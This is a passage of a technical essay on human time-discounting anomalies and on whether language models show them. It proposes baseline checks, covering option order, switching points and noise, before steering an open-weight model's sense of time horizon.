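Under exponential discounting, adding the same wait (a "front-end delay") before two rewards reduces both values by the same proportion, so it cannot change the choice. In 1994 Leonard Green and his colleagues offered people $20 now or $50 in three months, and then $20 in a week or $50 in three months and a week. Collins reports in *Exponential discounting anomalies* that equal added delays consistently moved people from the smaller reward to the larger one. In a similar experiment by Kirby and Herrnstein in 1995, 34 of 36 participants reversed their preference. Thaler gives the example that some people might take one apple today over two tomorrow, but nobody would take one apple in a year over two in a year and a day.

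A hyperbolic chooser behaves like this with no change in k. If f is the front-end delay and t is the time between the rewards, the indifference multiplier is

M = (1 + k(f + t)) / (1 + kf) = 1 + k′t, where k′ = k / (1 + kf)

An experimenter who ignores the front-end delay will estimate k′, which is lower than k. For k = 0.005 per day and a front-end delay of one year, k′ is about 0.0018. The frame gap, ln(1 + kf), is about 1.04 in this example. It shrinks as the chooser becomes more patient, falling to 0.07 at k = 0.0002. None of the other six anomalies follows from the hyperbolic formula alone.

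One pair of offers is a poor test because, under this formula, a hyperbolic chooser switches between Green's two questions only if k is between about 0.0167 and 0.0189 per day. Anyone more patient takes the $50 both times, and anyone less patient takes the $20. Experimenters therefore need to vary the amounts or delays and estimate a rate for each frame.

The evidence from people is more mixed than the early experiments suggest. *Four Score and Seven Years from Now* (Read, Frederick and colleagues, 2005) cites five examples of experiments that found the effect and four experiments that did not. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) found the effect in three experiments, but it was small. Moving both payments four or six months into the future lowered the implied annual discount rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

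### Splitting an interval

Many economists had inferred hyperbolic discounting from a different pattern, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows. Another group of Thaler's respondents wanted $20 after a month, $50 after a year or $100 after ten years instead of $15 now. Their discount rate falls even faster than the hyperbolic formula predicts, since the formula treats k as constant but the implied k falls about sevenfold between one month and ten years.

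In 2001 Read separated the effect of a reward's distance from the effect of the interval's length by measuring discounting over 24 months and over each of the three eight-month periods within them. People discounted less over the whole period than over the three parts combined, a pattern known as subadditivity. The rates for the three parts were about equal, with no sign of falling with distance.

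No discount function can produce it. If D(t) is the fraction of value left after t months, then

D(24)/D(0) = [D(8)/D(0)] × [D(16)/D(8)] × [D(24)/D(16)]

because the intermediate terms cancel. To take an invented example, someone who keeps 80 percent of the value over each eight-month period should keep 51 percent over the two years, but a subadditive chooser might keep 65 percent. Since the equation holds for every k, a change in k cannot create or remove the discrepancy.

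Holcomb and Nelson had obtained similar results in 1992 without interpreting them this way. Ruggeri and colleagues found subadditivity in 10.7 percent of participants, ranging from 2.7 percent in Lebanon to 20.7 percent in New Zealand. They note that their criterion was stricter for this anomaly than for the others, because a person had to discount more over each of two one-year intervals than over the two years together.

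Enke and colleagues argue that both subadditivity and the falling discount rate come from the difficulty of combining an amount with a delay. To test this, they removed the delay and asked people to value, for example, $50 that would shrink by 4 percent twelve times and then be paid immediately. The correct answer follows from exponential arithmetic, so any other answer is a mistake that loses money. People overvalued payments with many shrinking steps and undervalued payments with few, just as they do with long and short delays. The implied discount rate fell 86 percent as steeply as it did with real delays.

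Economists often describe a special preference for immediate rewards with a parameter β, which equals 1 when there is no such preference. Fitting the usual model to the shrinking payments gave a β of 0.85, even though all the money was payable immediately. Enke and colleagues also asked people how sure they were of their choices about delayed money, and repeated some questions to see whether the answers changed. In decisions with no sign of doubt or inconsistency, the fall in the discount rate was a tenth as large as in other decisions. Subadditivity appeared only among people who expressed doubt, and it was equally strong when nothing was delayed.

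People may make the two kinds of judgement in different ways. Repeated multiplication by 0.96 is hard, but someone thinking about a payment in a year may not be multiplying anything. The correlation of 0.34 between a person's answers to matching questions of the two kinds suggests a shared cause. That cause could simply be a habit of switching near the middle of a list of offers, because both tasks used the same list format. Even so, such a habit would be a way of handling a difficult question and not a preference about time.

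The front-end delay effect reversed with shrinking payments, and with real delays it was no stronger among uncertain people or when the researchers made the questions harder. So difficulty explains much of the apparent hyperbolic shape, but the front-end delay effect is better evidence about time preference.

### Delaying and speeding up

People ask for more to delay receiving something than they will pay to receive it sooner. *Frames of Mind in Intertemporal Choice* (Loewenstein, 1988) established this asymmetry experimentally. People who expected a video recorder in a year would pay $54 on average to have it immediately, while those who expected it immediately wanted $126 to wait a year. Both groups were valuing the same one-year delay.

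With money, people in the delay frame are entitled to $100 today and can choose $200 in a year instead. In the speed-up frame, they are entitled to $200 in a year and can choose $100 today instead. The asymmetry is reversed for payments. The discount people demand for paying early is larger than the surcharge they would accept for paying late. Scholten and Read cite seven studies that found the asymmetry for receipts and four that found it for payments.

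Loewenstein and Prelec explain it with reference points. Once someone expects $100 today, not receiving it feels like a loss, and the later payment has to compensate for that loss. In a simplified version of their model, where losses count λ times as much as gains and value is otherwise proportional to the amount, the multipliers are

M_delay = λ(1 + kt) and M_speed-up = (1 + kt)/λ

This gives the right direction, but strong loss aversion leads to odd results. Suppose that 1 + kt is 1.5 and losses count double. The person would want $300 to delay receiving $100 by a year. They would want $133 today to give up $100 due in a year, so they would turn down $120 today and wait a year for $100. Scholten and Read obtained better predictions by applying the reference point to time, so that delaying a receipt counts as losing time and speeding it up counts as gaining time.

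*Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice* (Weber, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) proposes a psychological mechanism called "query theory". According to the theory, people deciding whether to receive something now or later first think of reasons for the option they already expect, which makes it harder to recall reasons for the other option. Someone who expects a gift certificate today thinks first of why it would be good to have it now.

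In the delay frame of their first experiment, participants could exchange a $50 Amazon certificate available that day for a larger one in three months. In the speed-up frame, they could exchange a $75 certificate available in three months for a smaller one that day. One participant, selected in advance, would actually receive a certificate. On average, a dollar in a year was worth 34 cents in the delay frame and 57 cents in the speed-up frame. Over three months, these figures correspond to multipliers of roughly 1.31 and 1.15, and to a frame gap of about 0.7. Participants also typed their thoughts before choosing. Impatient thoughts came earlier in the delay frame than in the speed-up frame, and made up 39 percent of the total compared with 28 percent.

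People might have typed those thoughts to justify a decision they had already made, so in a second experiment the researchers controlled the order in which participants listed their reasons. When participants used the order that is natural according to the theory, the values were 28 cents for delay and 63 cents for speed-up. With the opposite order, the values were 41 and 48 cents, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The frame gap fell from about 1.1 to 0.2. This is unusually direct evidence about the cause of an anomaly, although each experiment had fewer than 200 participants and the remaining gap may be real.

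### Dates and hidden zeros

Read and colleagues found that people are more patient when shown a calendar date than when shown the length of the wait. In June 2003 they asked students at the London School of Economics to choose, for example, between £370 and £450, with the larger sum arriving nine months after the smaller one. One group saw the dates September 26, 2003 and June 25, 2004, while others saw 4 and 13 months, or 17 and 56 weeks. Over four such questions, students chose the later sum 59 percent of the time with dates, 27 percent with months and 19 percent with weeks.

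The date/delay effect also appeared when people filled in a missing amount or time instead of choosing. In another experiment, two participants would receive one of their choices by bank transfer. Participants chose the later sum 65 percent of the time when the options were described with dates and 22 percent of the time when they were described with delays. The differences are large, but the samples were small and came mostly from one university. Ruggeri and colleagues did not include this anomaly in their international study.

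Read and colleagues suggest that a duration draws attention to the wait, while a date draws attention to the moment when the money arrives and what it will be worth then. Another possible explanation is that people who see two dates don't work out the interval between them. A group shown both the date and the delay chose the later sum 21 percent of the time, close to the 19 percent with delays alone and well below the 40 percent with dates alone. That result fits either explanation, since stating the delay both draws attention to the wait and saves people the calculation.

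The wording of times also affects other anomalies. In a fifth experiment, Read and colleagues found hyperbolic discounting when times were described as delays but not when they were described as dates. A front-end delay test that uses dates could therefore miss an effect that it would find with delays.

The hidden-zero effect involves an even smaller change. In 2008, Magen, Dweck and Gross gave people choices such as $5 now or $6.20 later (an example from the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *In Money Matters, Patience can Profit*). Another version stated the zeros, offering $5 now and $0 later, or $0 now and $6.20 later. The zeros add no information, but they made people more patient. *The Hidden-Zero Effect*, by Gross, Magen and Dweck, describes two online samples, one choosing between hypothetical rewards and the other between real ones. Dang, Liu and colleagues (2021)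 studied the effect again in *The Beauty of the Zero*, with offers such as $4.30 today or $7.50 in 22 days.

Later experiments reproduced the effect and traced it to one of the zeros. Adding "and $0 later" to the smaller reward makes people more patient, while adding "$0 now" to the larger reward makes little difference. One explanation is that people already think about what they give up by waiting, but need a reminder of what they give up by not waiting. As in query theory, the choice would then change because the prompt brings to mind a reason people would otherwise have missed. Because the two zeros have different effects, testing each in a separate frame is more informative than testing both in one.

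### Interest rates and investments

In the usual experiment, people compare two amounts of money. Read, Frederick and Scholten (2012) expressed the same trade-offs in other terms in *DRIFT*. Their participants could take $700 or $70,000 now, or wait one, three or ten years for more. Some questions gave the extra dollars, and others gave the total percentage gain or the annual interest rate. The table shows the percentage of choices to wait in the groups that saw the later option described as an investment.

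| Description of the return | $700: 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | $70,000: 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra dollars | 23 | 20 | 30 | 66 | 64 | 62 |
| Total percentage | 35 | 42 | 46 | 56 | 63 | 67 |
| Annual interest rate | 50 | 43 | 39 | 65 | 55 | 48 |

When the question stated the return in extra dollars, people were 40 percentage points more likely to wait for the large sum than for the small one, averaged over the three delays. The difference was 21 points when the question gave the return as a total percentage and 12 points when it gave an annual interest rate. So most of the magnitude effect in this experiment depended on how the question stated the return.

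The direction of the delay effect depended on how the interest was expressed. Someone who discounts at a constant exponential rate should give the same answer at every delay, because the interest rate offered does not change. With total percentages, people became more willing to wait as the delay grew, which is the usual sign of a falling discount rate, but with annual rates they became less willing. With extra dollars, patience rose slightly with delay for $700 and fell slightly for $70,000.

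Read, Frederick and Scholten attribute these results to attention. In their model, people weigh the wait against several features of the return, including the absolute difference, the proportional difference and the interest rate. The wording of the choice determines which feature gets the most weight. The extra dollars grow with the size of the offer, so attention to them produces a magnitude effect. If the annual rate is 4 percent for both a one-year and a ten-year wait, people who attend mainly to the rate find the longer wait less attractive, because it offers no higher rate.

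Difficulty with the calculation probably explains part of this, since showing an annual rate spares people some arithmetic. But if showing the rate only removed errors from the choices of people with constant discount rates, willingness to wait should have been the same at every delay. In both rows of offers it fell as delays grew, so showing the rate seems to have introduced its own bias.

The word "invest" had a separate effect. When the question gave extra dollars without mentioning investing, the percentages for $70,000 were 47, 45 and 55, compared with 66, 64 and 62 with investment wording. People may treat the money as something to save when the question mentions investing, and otherwise as something to spend. If large sums prompt thoughts about investing, the magnitude effect is hard to interpret, although the investment wording made more difference for large sums than for small ones.

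### Whether people have one patience trait

If each person had a single level of patience, people who discount money steeply should also discount health and other goods steeply. There is some evidence for this. Enke and colleagues cite many studies in which choices about money predict saving, education, exercise or food choices. But in the 1990s, the psychologist Gretchen Chapman and her co-workers asked the same people about money and health and found only weak correlations between the two discount rates.

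A weak correlation can also come from noisy measurement. Enke and colleagues note that their correlation of 0.34 between delayed and shrinking payments is about as high as the correlation between the same people's identical money choices several months apart. If people's answers about money correlate this weakly with their own later answers, those answers are unlikely to correlate strongly with answers about health. The comparison also implies that people's mistakes in valuing the shrinking payments, which is an arithmetic task, predict their apparent patience about as well as an earlier measurement of that patience does.

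Differences in how people discount gains and payments are a clearer reason to doubt that they use a single discount rate. When prices are rising very fast, it makes sense to take money early and pay bills late, and both choices imply a high discount rate. In countries with severe hyperinflation, Ruggeri and colleagues found extreme discounting of gains but not of payments, whereas a single rate that responded to circumstances would have risen for both.

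Their data also suggest that the anomalies are concentrated in some people. Each of the four main anomalies appeared in at least 13.8 percent of participants, and one of them, the sign effect, appeared in 40.1 percent. If the anomalies were independent, at least 62 percent of participants should have shown one or more. Only 54 percent did, and 33 percent showed more than one.

The design of the questions could have produced much of this clustering. The magnitude, sign, front-end delay and delay/speed-up tests all start from a preference for a smaller sum now over a larger one later. Someone who chooses to wait cannot show any of the four anomalies in the expected direction, while someone who prefers the immediate sum could show them all. The clustering is therefore weak evidence that the anomalies share a psychological cause.

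The relation between the anomalies and overall discounting has a similar problem. People with higher discounting scores were more likely to show the magnitude effect, but less likely to show the front-end delay and delay/speed-up effects. Under the hyperbolic formula, less patient people should have a larger front-end gap. But people who take the immediate sum in every question never switch, so a test that counts switches will miss any difference in their underlying rates between frames. Measuring frame gaps instead would reduce this problem if the offers cover a wide enough range.

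### Patience and presentation

The anomalies can be sorted by what changes between the frames and by whether a chooser with one fixed k would show them.

| Anomaly | Do both frames offer the same sums at the same times? | Would a fixed hyperbolic k produce it? | Best-supported influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end delay | No | Yes | Nearness of the first reward |
| Magnitude | No | No | Attention to the absolute difference in money |
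| Sign | No | No | Different treatment of gains and losses |
| Subadditivity | No | No | Difficulty of combining amount and delay |
| Delay/speed-up | Yes | No | Reference points and the order of reasons |
| Date/delay | Yes | No | Attention to the length of the wait |
| Hidden zero | Yes | No | Attention to what the sooner choice gives up |

The front-end delay effect bears most directly on patience, because its expected size depends on k and difficulty does not seem to explain it. The effect is small in people and sensitive to how times are worded, so measuring it requires many offers. A very patient chooser could show almost none of it.

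The delay/speed-up, date/delay and hidden-zero effects come mainly from how the choice is presented. Someone who cared only about how much money arrives and when would have no reason to answer differently in the two frames. Subadditivity belongs in the same group, even though its questions cover different intervals. No discount function can make discounting over a whole interval inconsistent with discounting over its parts, so the cause must lie in how people evaluate each question.

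The magnitude and sign effects are harder to classify as either preferences or responses to wording. A person may reasonably find $15 not worth waiting for, or dislike owing money, without being misled by the wording. But the interest-rate experiments show that much of the magnitude effect depends on presentation, and the sign effect may have more to do with debt than with time. Both effects reveal something about how people value money, so an experimenter can use them to study patience only after separating the two.

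Query theory makes the division between a person's discount rate and the effects of presentation less sharp. In the delay frame, Weber and colleagues' participants valued a dollar in a year at 28 cents when they first listed reasons for taking the certificate that day, and at 41 cents when they first listed reasons for waiting, even though the offer was the same. If reasons come to mind in some order whenever people choose, people may have no underlying discount rate that is free of the effects of presentation, though some rates may be more stable than others across different ways of asking.

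## Which anomalies language models show before steering

Before steering a model, an experimenter has to know which of the seven anomalies it already shows. If the model already discounts $100 and $1,000 at the same rate, the experimenter learns nothing about the vector from finding equal rates after steering. An anomaly that appears only under steering is harder to interpret. The vector might encode something human-like about time, or it might push the model toward one option slightly more strongly in one frame than in the other.

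At baseline, the model also has to wait in some offers and not in others. If it always waits or never waits, its measured frame gap is zero whatever its preferences are.

### Effects that match people's and effects that don't

The preprint *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* comes closest to a baseline for the proposed test. The models it tested showed the magnitude, sign and hidden-zero effects, as people do. Unlike people, they discounted exponentially rather than hyperbolically and showed no decimal effect, a minor anomaly in which uneven cents make people more patient. The review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* covers three experiments in which Fassbender and colleagues found the decimal effect, using amounts such as $11.72 and $11.00.

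If the model to be steered also discounts exponentially, it should show no front-end delay effect at baseline, and a vector that changed only its discount rate could not create one. If the effect appeared under steering, the vector would have changed the shape of the discount curve or done something unrelated to discounting.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reached a different conclusion about the curve. It offered GPT-4o $1,000 now or various sums after 1 to 60 months, and a hyperbola fitted the choices closely. The models may differ, but hyperbolic and exponential curves are also hard to tell apart when discounting is shallow. Suppose a model chooses to wait 60 months only if the sum at least doubles. For a 30-month wait, the sum would have to be 1.5 times as large under hyperbolic discounting and 1.41 times as large under exponential discounting, a difference of only 6 percent. The main analysis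 in *Utility Engineering* also excluded models without consistent curves, so its result can't be generalised to language models as a whole.

Testing directly for the front-end delay effect is safer. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tested for it with a near pair of rewards and a distant pair, and counted a model as hyperbolic only if it switched from the smaller reward in the near pair to the larger one in the distant pair. The models answered on a seven-point scale, which could also reveal shifts too small to count as a switch.

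### Recall, word associations and arithmetic

The framing preprint takes the two mismatches as evidence that the models were not simply reproducing published findings. This argument is stronger for the discount curve than for the decimal effect, because hyperbolic discounting is the most famous result in this literature, and a model reciting the literature should be more likely to show it than the hidden-zero effect. The decimal effect is little known, so a model that had learned only the well-known anomalies should lack it anyway.

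Even the exponential curve does not rule out recall, because finance textbooks teach exponential discounting as the correct method. A model could have learned its curve from those textbooks and its magnitude effect from the psychology literature. It could also have learned the magnitude effect from ordinary writing, in which people discuss large sums as savings and small ones as spending money. The model would then still be imitating what it had read, even without knowledge of a published anomaly.

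Language models can use the vocabulary of the discounting literature. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reports an exchange in which a model compared 20 cents in four weeks with a payment in one week that started at 20 cents and fell one cent at a time. The model switched to the later payment when the earlier one reached 16 cents. Asked why, it mentioned a common pattern of people "often exhibiting hyperbolic discounting". But a single list with fixed dates can't show hyperbolic discounting, which concerns how choices change when the delays change. The model also gave this explanation after choosing, so the exchange is not evidence that recalling the literature produced the choice.

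Under the preprint's own explanation, the semantic-association hypothesis, a frame changes choices because its words lie close to words for the present or the future. The hypothesis is based on embeddings, the vectors in which a model stores the meanings of words and phrases. Large amounts of money lay closer than small ones to words about delay and the future, and this association might make the model more likely to wait when the offer is large.

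The observation that large sums lie closer to the future is not enough to explain the magnitude effect. Suppose this closeness acts on each option separately, so that the later option gains an advantage f(y) − f(x), where f measures how close an amount lies to the future and x and y are the sooner and later sums. If f rises with the logarithm of the amount, the advantage is the same for $100 and $150 as for $1,000 and $1,500, and there is no magnitude effect. The hypothesis therefore also requires either that f rises faster than the logarithm or that the amounts influence the choice as a whole.

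The hidden-zero effect offers a cleaner test. Adding "$0 later" to the sooner reward introduces a word about the future, while adding "$0 now" to the later reward introduces one about the present. If such words shift a model's overall choice toward the time they refer to, adding "$0 later" should make the model more patient and adding "$0 now" should make it less patient. In people, only adding "$0 later" makes much difference.

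Evidence from people gives some reason to doubt that word associations matter much when a question states the times, as questions about delayed money normally do. In nine studies with 3,744 participants, Banerjee and Urminsky varied whether the options used the present or the future tense. The tense affected choices mainly when nothing else indicated the timing, apparently because participants drew inferences from it. Models might respond more to associations than people do. But the preprint also suggests that people's biases may come partly from how words are organised in semantic space, and these results count against that suggestion.

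The magnitude effect may instead come from how people and models compare numbers. *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect in a preference-matching task* reports four studies in which the effect was smaller when the task expressed differences as percentages rather than in currency. Read, Frederick and Scholten's interest-rate experiments found the same. An association between large sums and the future should survive this change of wording, because $70,000 now is still a large sum when the return is given as a percentage, whereas an effect that comes from comparing absolute differences should shrink.

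*Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* makes it more plausible that anomalies in models also have a numerical source. If training on arithmetic is enough to predict people's choices, a model may not need text about saving or self-control to represent offers in a human-like way. But predicting people's choices is a weaker result than making the same choices. A model's representation of numbers could contain what a predictor needs even if the model would show no anomaly when asked to choose.

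These explanations imply different effects of steering. If the magnitude effect comes from comparing numbers, a vector that changes only patience may not change the comparison. If it comes from associations with the future, a horizon direction might well interact with it, since researchers build such directions from text about the present and the future. Testing the unsteered model with both currency and percentage wording would help distinguish these cases.

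### Models that don't trade money against time

A discount rate is meaningful only if it takes more money to make a model choose a longer wait. Early models often failed this condition. GPT-3.5's choices did not depend on how much larger the later reward was, however short the delay. No amount of extra money could compensate for the delay, so there was no switching point to measure.

*LLM economicus?* (2024) therefore included a competence test, which checked that a model preferred some money to none and that a reward's value fell steadily as the delay grew. The experiment then compared immediate sums between $0 and $1,000 with $1,000 delayed by between one month and 50 years. It found the immediate sum at each delay for which the model chose each option half the time, and fitted a hyperbolic k to those sums. The test matters because fitting usually returns some value of k even when the choices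 make no sense.

Newer models can fail as well. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several open-weight models with later rewards of about $25, $55 and $85, among others. They presented the main offers in both orders and fitted the probability of waiting as

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b_d d + b_r r)

where d is the time between the rewards, r is the extra money as a fraction of the sooner sum, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero, which gives

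r = −b₀/b_r − (b_d/b_r) d

A hyperbolic discounter offered the sooner sum today is indifferent at r = kd, so the slope −b_d/b_r corresponds to the discount rate k. The first term is a premium for waiting at all, however short the delay.

The extra money required rose with the length of the wait for Qwen3-8B, giving the expected positive slope, but the slope was negative for Qwen3-4B when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Most of the other models also lacked the expected pattern. An experimenter could not compute a frame gap for a model with a negative rate, because a negative rate has no logarithm.

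The design may have contributed to the negative slope. If the researchers assigned the delays in the order they list them, the offers with the largest premiums tended to have the shortest delays. A linear model can then fail to separate the effect of delay from that of the premium if the premium's effect is nonlinear. But Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern with the same offers, so the design alone can't explain the reversal.

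Tak and colleagues also collected answers relevant to the front-end delay effect. They offered seven pairs of sums, such as $20 and $25, with the rewards today and in 14 days, in 14 and 28 days, and in 28 and 42 days. Comparing these answers would show what happens when both rewards are delayed by the same additional time. However, the questions give the sooner delay in days and the later one in weeks, which complicates the comparison because the wording of delays affects people's choices.

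The same offers also include intervals of 28 and 42 days, so they can in principle test subadditivity, but the premiums range only from 17 to 43 percent. A consistent chooser who wants 17 percent extra for each fortnight would want 36 percent for 28 days, which just fits in that range, and 59 percent for 42 days, which is well above the largest premium on offer.

Another of their experiments suggests that the delay/speed-up asymmetry might look different in models. People usually demand more to sell an object than they would pay for it, which is consistent with giving extra weight to losses. Unsteered Qwen3-4B showed the reverse pattern, with an average selling price of $5.17 and an average buying price of $7.89. If the same pattern held for delayed money, the model would accept less to delay a payment than it would give up to speed one up. This extrapolates from mugs and notebooks to money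 over time, so it would need to be tested.

### Two discount rates from one questionnaire

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used the Kirby questionnaire, a standard set of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. A typical item, quoted in *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025), is a choice between $80 today and $85 in 157 days. Someone indifferent between these has a discount rate k of (85/80 − 1)/157, or about 0.0004 per day. A respondent's score is the value of k, out of many tried, that agrees with the most answers.

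By this method, k was 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B and versions of Gemini and Claude. The best-fitting rates agreed with 24 or 25 of the 27 answers, and all were far below the human figure of 0.013. But the questionnaire has only nine levels of k, each about 2.5 times the one below it, so the three models at 0.0016 may still discount at different rates.

The researchers then kept each item's immediate sum and delay fixed and searched for the later sum at which the Qwen models changed their answer, trying sums up to 20 times the immediate one. The models answered in a single word in one condition and reasoned briefly before answering in the other.

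| Model and response | k from the questionnaire | Items with a switching point | Median k at the switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one word | 0.0025 | 26 of 27 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | not reported | 10 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B, one word | 0.0016 | 8 of 27 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | not reported | 12 of 27 | 0.046 |

Qwen3-4B's discount rate is about a fifth of the human rate when measured with the questionnaire, but slightly above the human rate when measured with the search. The search estimates also vary greatly between items, with a maximum of 0.657. This weakens the claim that unsteered models are several times more patient than people, at least for this model.

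Some of the answers are hard to reconcile with any discount rate. Qwen3-4B, when it reasoned first, preferred $31 today to $620 in a week because it would have immediate access to the money. With a k of 0.0025, it should have accepted anything above $31.54 in a week. While playing a heroin user, it turned down $924 in 160 days for $47 today, but accepted $925 after nearly the same reasoning, which still supported taking the $47.

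The search procedure may explain part of the disagreement. It repeatedly halves the range of possible amounts, which works only if a model that waits for one sum also waits for every larger sum. If the model switches back and forth as the sum grows, the search stops at one of several switching points, and the resulting k is partly accidental. A missing switching point is ambiguous unless the experimenter records which option the model kept choosing. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the missing points to extreme impatience, but a model that always waits has no switching point either. Qwen3-8B, playing the heroin user, once chose to wait 117 days for $54 when it could have had the same amount sooner.

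That persona provides some evidence about recall. The study that introduced the questionnaire found that heroin patients discounted about twice as steeply as other people. In one-word answers, the persona raised the Qwen models' discount rates by a fairly similar factor, about 1.6. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, it chose the later sum on 22 of the 27 items and wrote that waiting might help it stay focused on recovery. Those answers seem to reflect a common story about how people in treatment should behave rather than the published finding.

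The questionnaire can also test for the magnitude effect, because it repeats each of the nine levels of k with small, medium and large rewards. For example, a choice between $20 today and $55 in a week corresponds to a k of about 0.25, as does a choice between $31 today and $85 in a week. Scoring the three sizes separately would give three discount rates per model. *A systematic review of delay discounting among workers* found four studies in which people discounted large rewards less steeply than small to medium ones.

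This test would be coarse because the large rewards, $75 to $85, are only about three times the small ones, and moving up or down one level changes the logarithm of k by about 0.9. Using the exact switching points would be more sensitive. Qwen3-4B has them for almost every item when it answers in one word, so splitting the existing results by reward size is an easy first step. The split would be informative only if repeating the search with differently worded questions gave similar switching points.

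### Option order and model size

Some apparent time preferences are preferences for an option's position in the prompt. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models 960 prompts each that offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. They presented every choice in both orders. The table shows how often five of the models chose the later sum when the prompt gave no time horizon.

| Model | Later sum listed second (%) | Later sum listed first (%) |
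|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96 | 92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 83 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly chose whichever option came second, so their overall rates of choosing the later sum, 62 and 55 percent, are not good evidence of moderate patience. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was stable here, but when the prompt stated a horizon of one to five years, it gave the same answer in both orders in at most 6 percent of pairs, and the size of the later sum made almost no difference.

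The high percentages in the other rows are weak evidence of patience because the offers are so generous. A hyperbolic chooser with a k below about 0.0015 would wait for $100,000, and any hyperbolic chooser would wait for $500,000. Under the hyperbolic formula, even an extremely impatient chooser will wait if the ratio of the sums is larger than the ratio of the delays. $500,000 is 25 times the sooner sum, and ten years is only 20 times as long as six months. These prompts are therefore of little use for measuring discount rates, though they are good at revealing order effects.

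The GPT-5.4 results also can't establish a magnitude effect. The model chose the later sum in 62.5 percent of prompts when that sum was $100,000 and in all of them when it was $300,000. But the sooner sum stayed at $20,000, so the return for waiting rose along with the amount. A magnitude test has to scale both sums together, as Mráz and Shenk did in their money task. However, their prompt always names the immediate sum first, so their unsteered multiplier of 2.67 includes any preference for the first or second option.

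Larger models may have a different set of anomalies. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that answers to questions about preferences became more human-like as models became larger or more advanced. *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (Leng and Nguyen) also found familiar human biases in several current models, and examined whether risk and time preferences are linked inside them. If these preferences are linked, a baseline should state that both payments are certain, because a change in attitude to risk could otherwise be mistaken for a change in patience.

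Even the strongest models can express different preferences depending on how they are asked. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes an experiment with 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and two other models. The models often chose the safer of two gambles but put a higher value on the riskier one, even at their highest reasoning settings. The experiment tested risk, but the same could happen with delayed rewards. A discount rate estimated from choices should therefore not be compared with one estimated from stated values as if only the framing differed.

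Nobody appears to have measured all seven anomalies in the frontier models of late 2026. This gap matters less for the proposed test, because outside researchers can't add vectors to models whose weights are private. They need a baseline for the open-weight model they intend to steer, measured in the same reasoning mode, because Tak and colleagues found that switching reasoning on or off changed Qwen3-8B's indifference points. The kind of task also matters, since *What Do LLMs Want?*, by Cook, Modig and colleagues, reports that models' economic preferences are easier to shift in simple settings than in complex, dynamic ones.

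### An entry check before steering

An anomaly should enter the steering experiment only if the unsteered model shows it reliably. This requires presenting every offer in both orders, even if the experimenter cares only about the difference between frames. One might expect a preference for a position to cancel when comparing two frames, but often it won't. Suppose the probability of waiting is

P(later) = σ(s(ln m − ln M) + b)

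where m is the offered ratio of later to sooner reward and M is the model's true indifference multiplier. The choice sensitivity s is how sharply the choices respond to differences in value, and b is a push toward the later option because of its position. The model then appears to be indifferent at

ln M′ = ln M − b/s

so the same push distorts the estimate more when choice sensitivity is low.

In an invented example, M is 2 and b is 0.5 in both frames, but sensitivity is 2 in one frame and 1 in the other. The measured multipliers are then 1.56 and 1.21. At the same delay, these imply a frame gap of 0.96, although the model has one discount rate. Reversing the order changes the sign of b and gives multipliers of 2.57 and 3.30. Within each frame, the geometric mean of the estimates from the two orders is 2, so the false gap disappears. If order determines nearly every answer, as it did for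 Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 at horizons of one to five years, averaging can't recover a preference, and the experimenter should exclude those items.

The model must also have a measurable switching point in each frame. It should take the sooner sum at low ratios and the later sum at high ones, switching once within the tested range. Testing a full grid of ratios is safer than binary search, because a grid shows whether the model switches more than once. The multiplier should also rise with the delay. If it doesn't, the model may still be useful for studying how steering affects text, but it has no discount rate for steering to change.

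The frame gap then has to exceed the noise. If the model always picks its most probable answer, it will give the same answer each time a question is repeated, so rewording the question without changing its meaning is a better way to measure this noise. If the logarithm of k has a standard deviation of 0.6 across wordings, and the experimenter uses ten independent wordings in each frame, the standard error of the gap is 0.6 × √(2/10), or about 0.27. A gap of 0.7 would then be convincing, while a gap of 0.4 could easily be due to chance. A gap near zero is convincing evidence that the anomaly is missing only if the standard error is small compared with the effect the experimenter hoped to find.

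Some of the rewording should also make textbook examples unrecognisable. A familiar test of hyperbolic discounting compares $100 today or $110 tomorrow with $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. The experimenter could change the amounts to $370 and $407, and the later dates to 47 and 48 days. The premium and the one-day interval stay the same, but these numbers are much less likely to have appeared together in the model's training data. If the anomaly appears only in the familiar version, the model is probably recalling the example. If it appears in both, the model may still be drawing on descriptions of the general finding in its training data, so the test should include a few less famous effects. For example, people who see annual interest rates tend to become less patient as delays grow. A model that reproduces only the famous effects would be a poor subject for the steering test, because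 a vector might change how readily it recalls the literature without changing how it values a delayed reward.

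## What each explanation of the direction predicts

Suppose an open-weight model passes this entry check, and adding a horizon direction then makes it choose to wait more often. Several different changes inside the model could cause this, and they would affect the anomalies differently. The predictions below follow from an equation for the model's choices, which lets us work out these differences before running the experiment. Numbers in the examples are invented unless a source is cited.

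### The choice model

An offer consists of a sooner sum x after a front-end delay d, and a later sum y after a further wait T. Under hyperbolic discounting, these are worth x / (1 + kd) and y / (1 + k(d + T)). The log odds of choosing the later sum, L, depend on the logarithm of the ratio of the two values:

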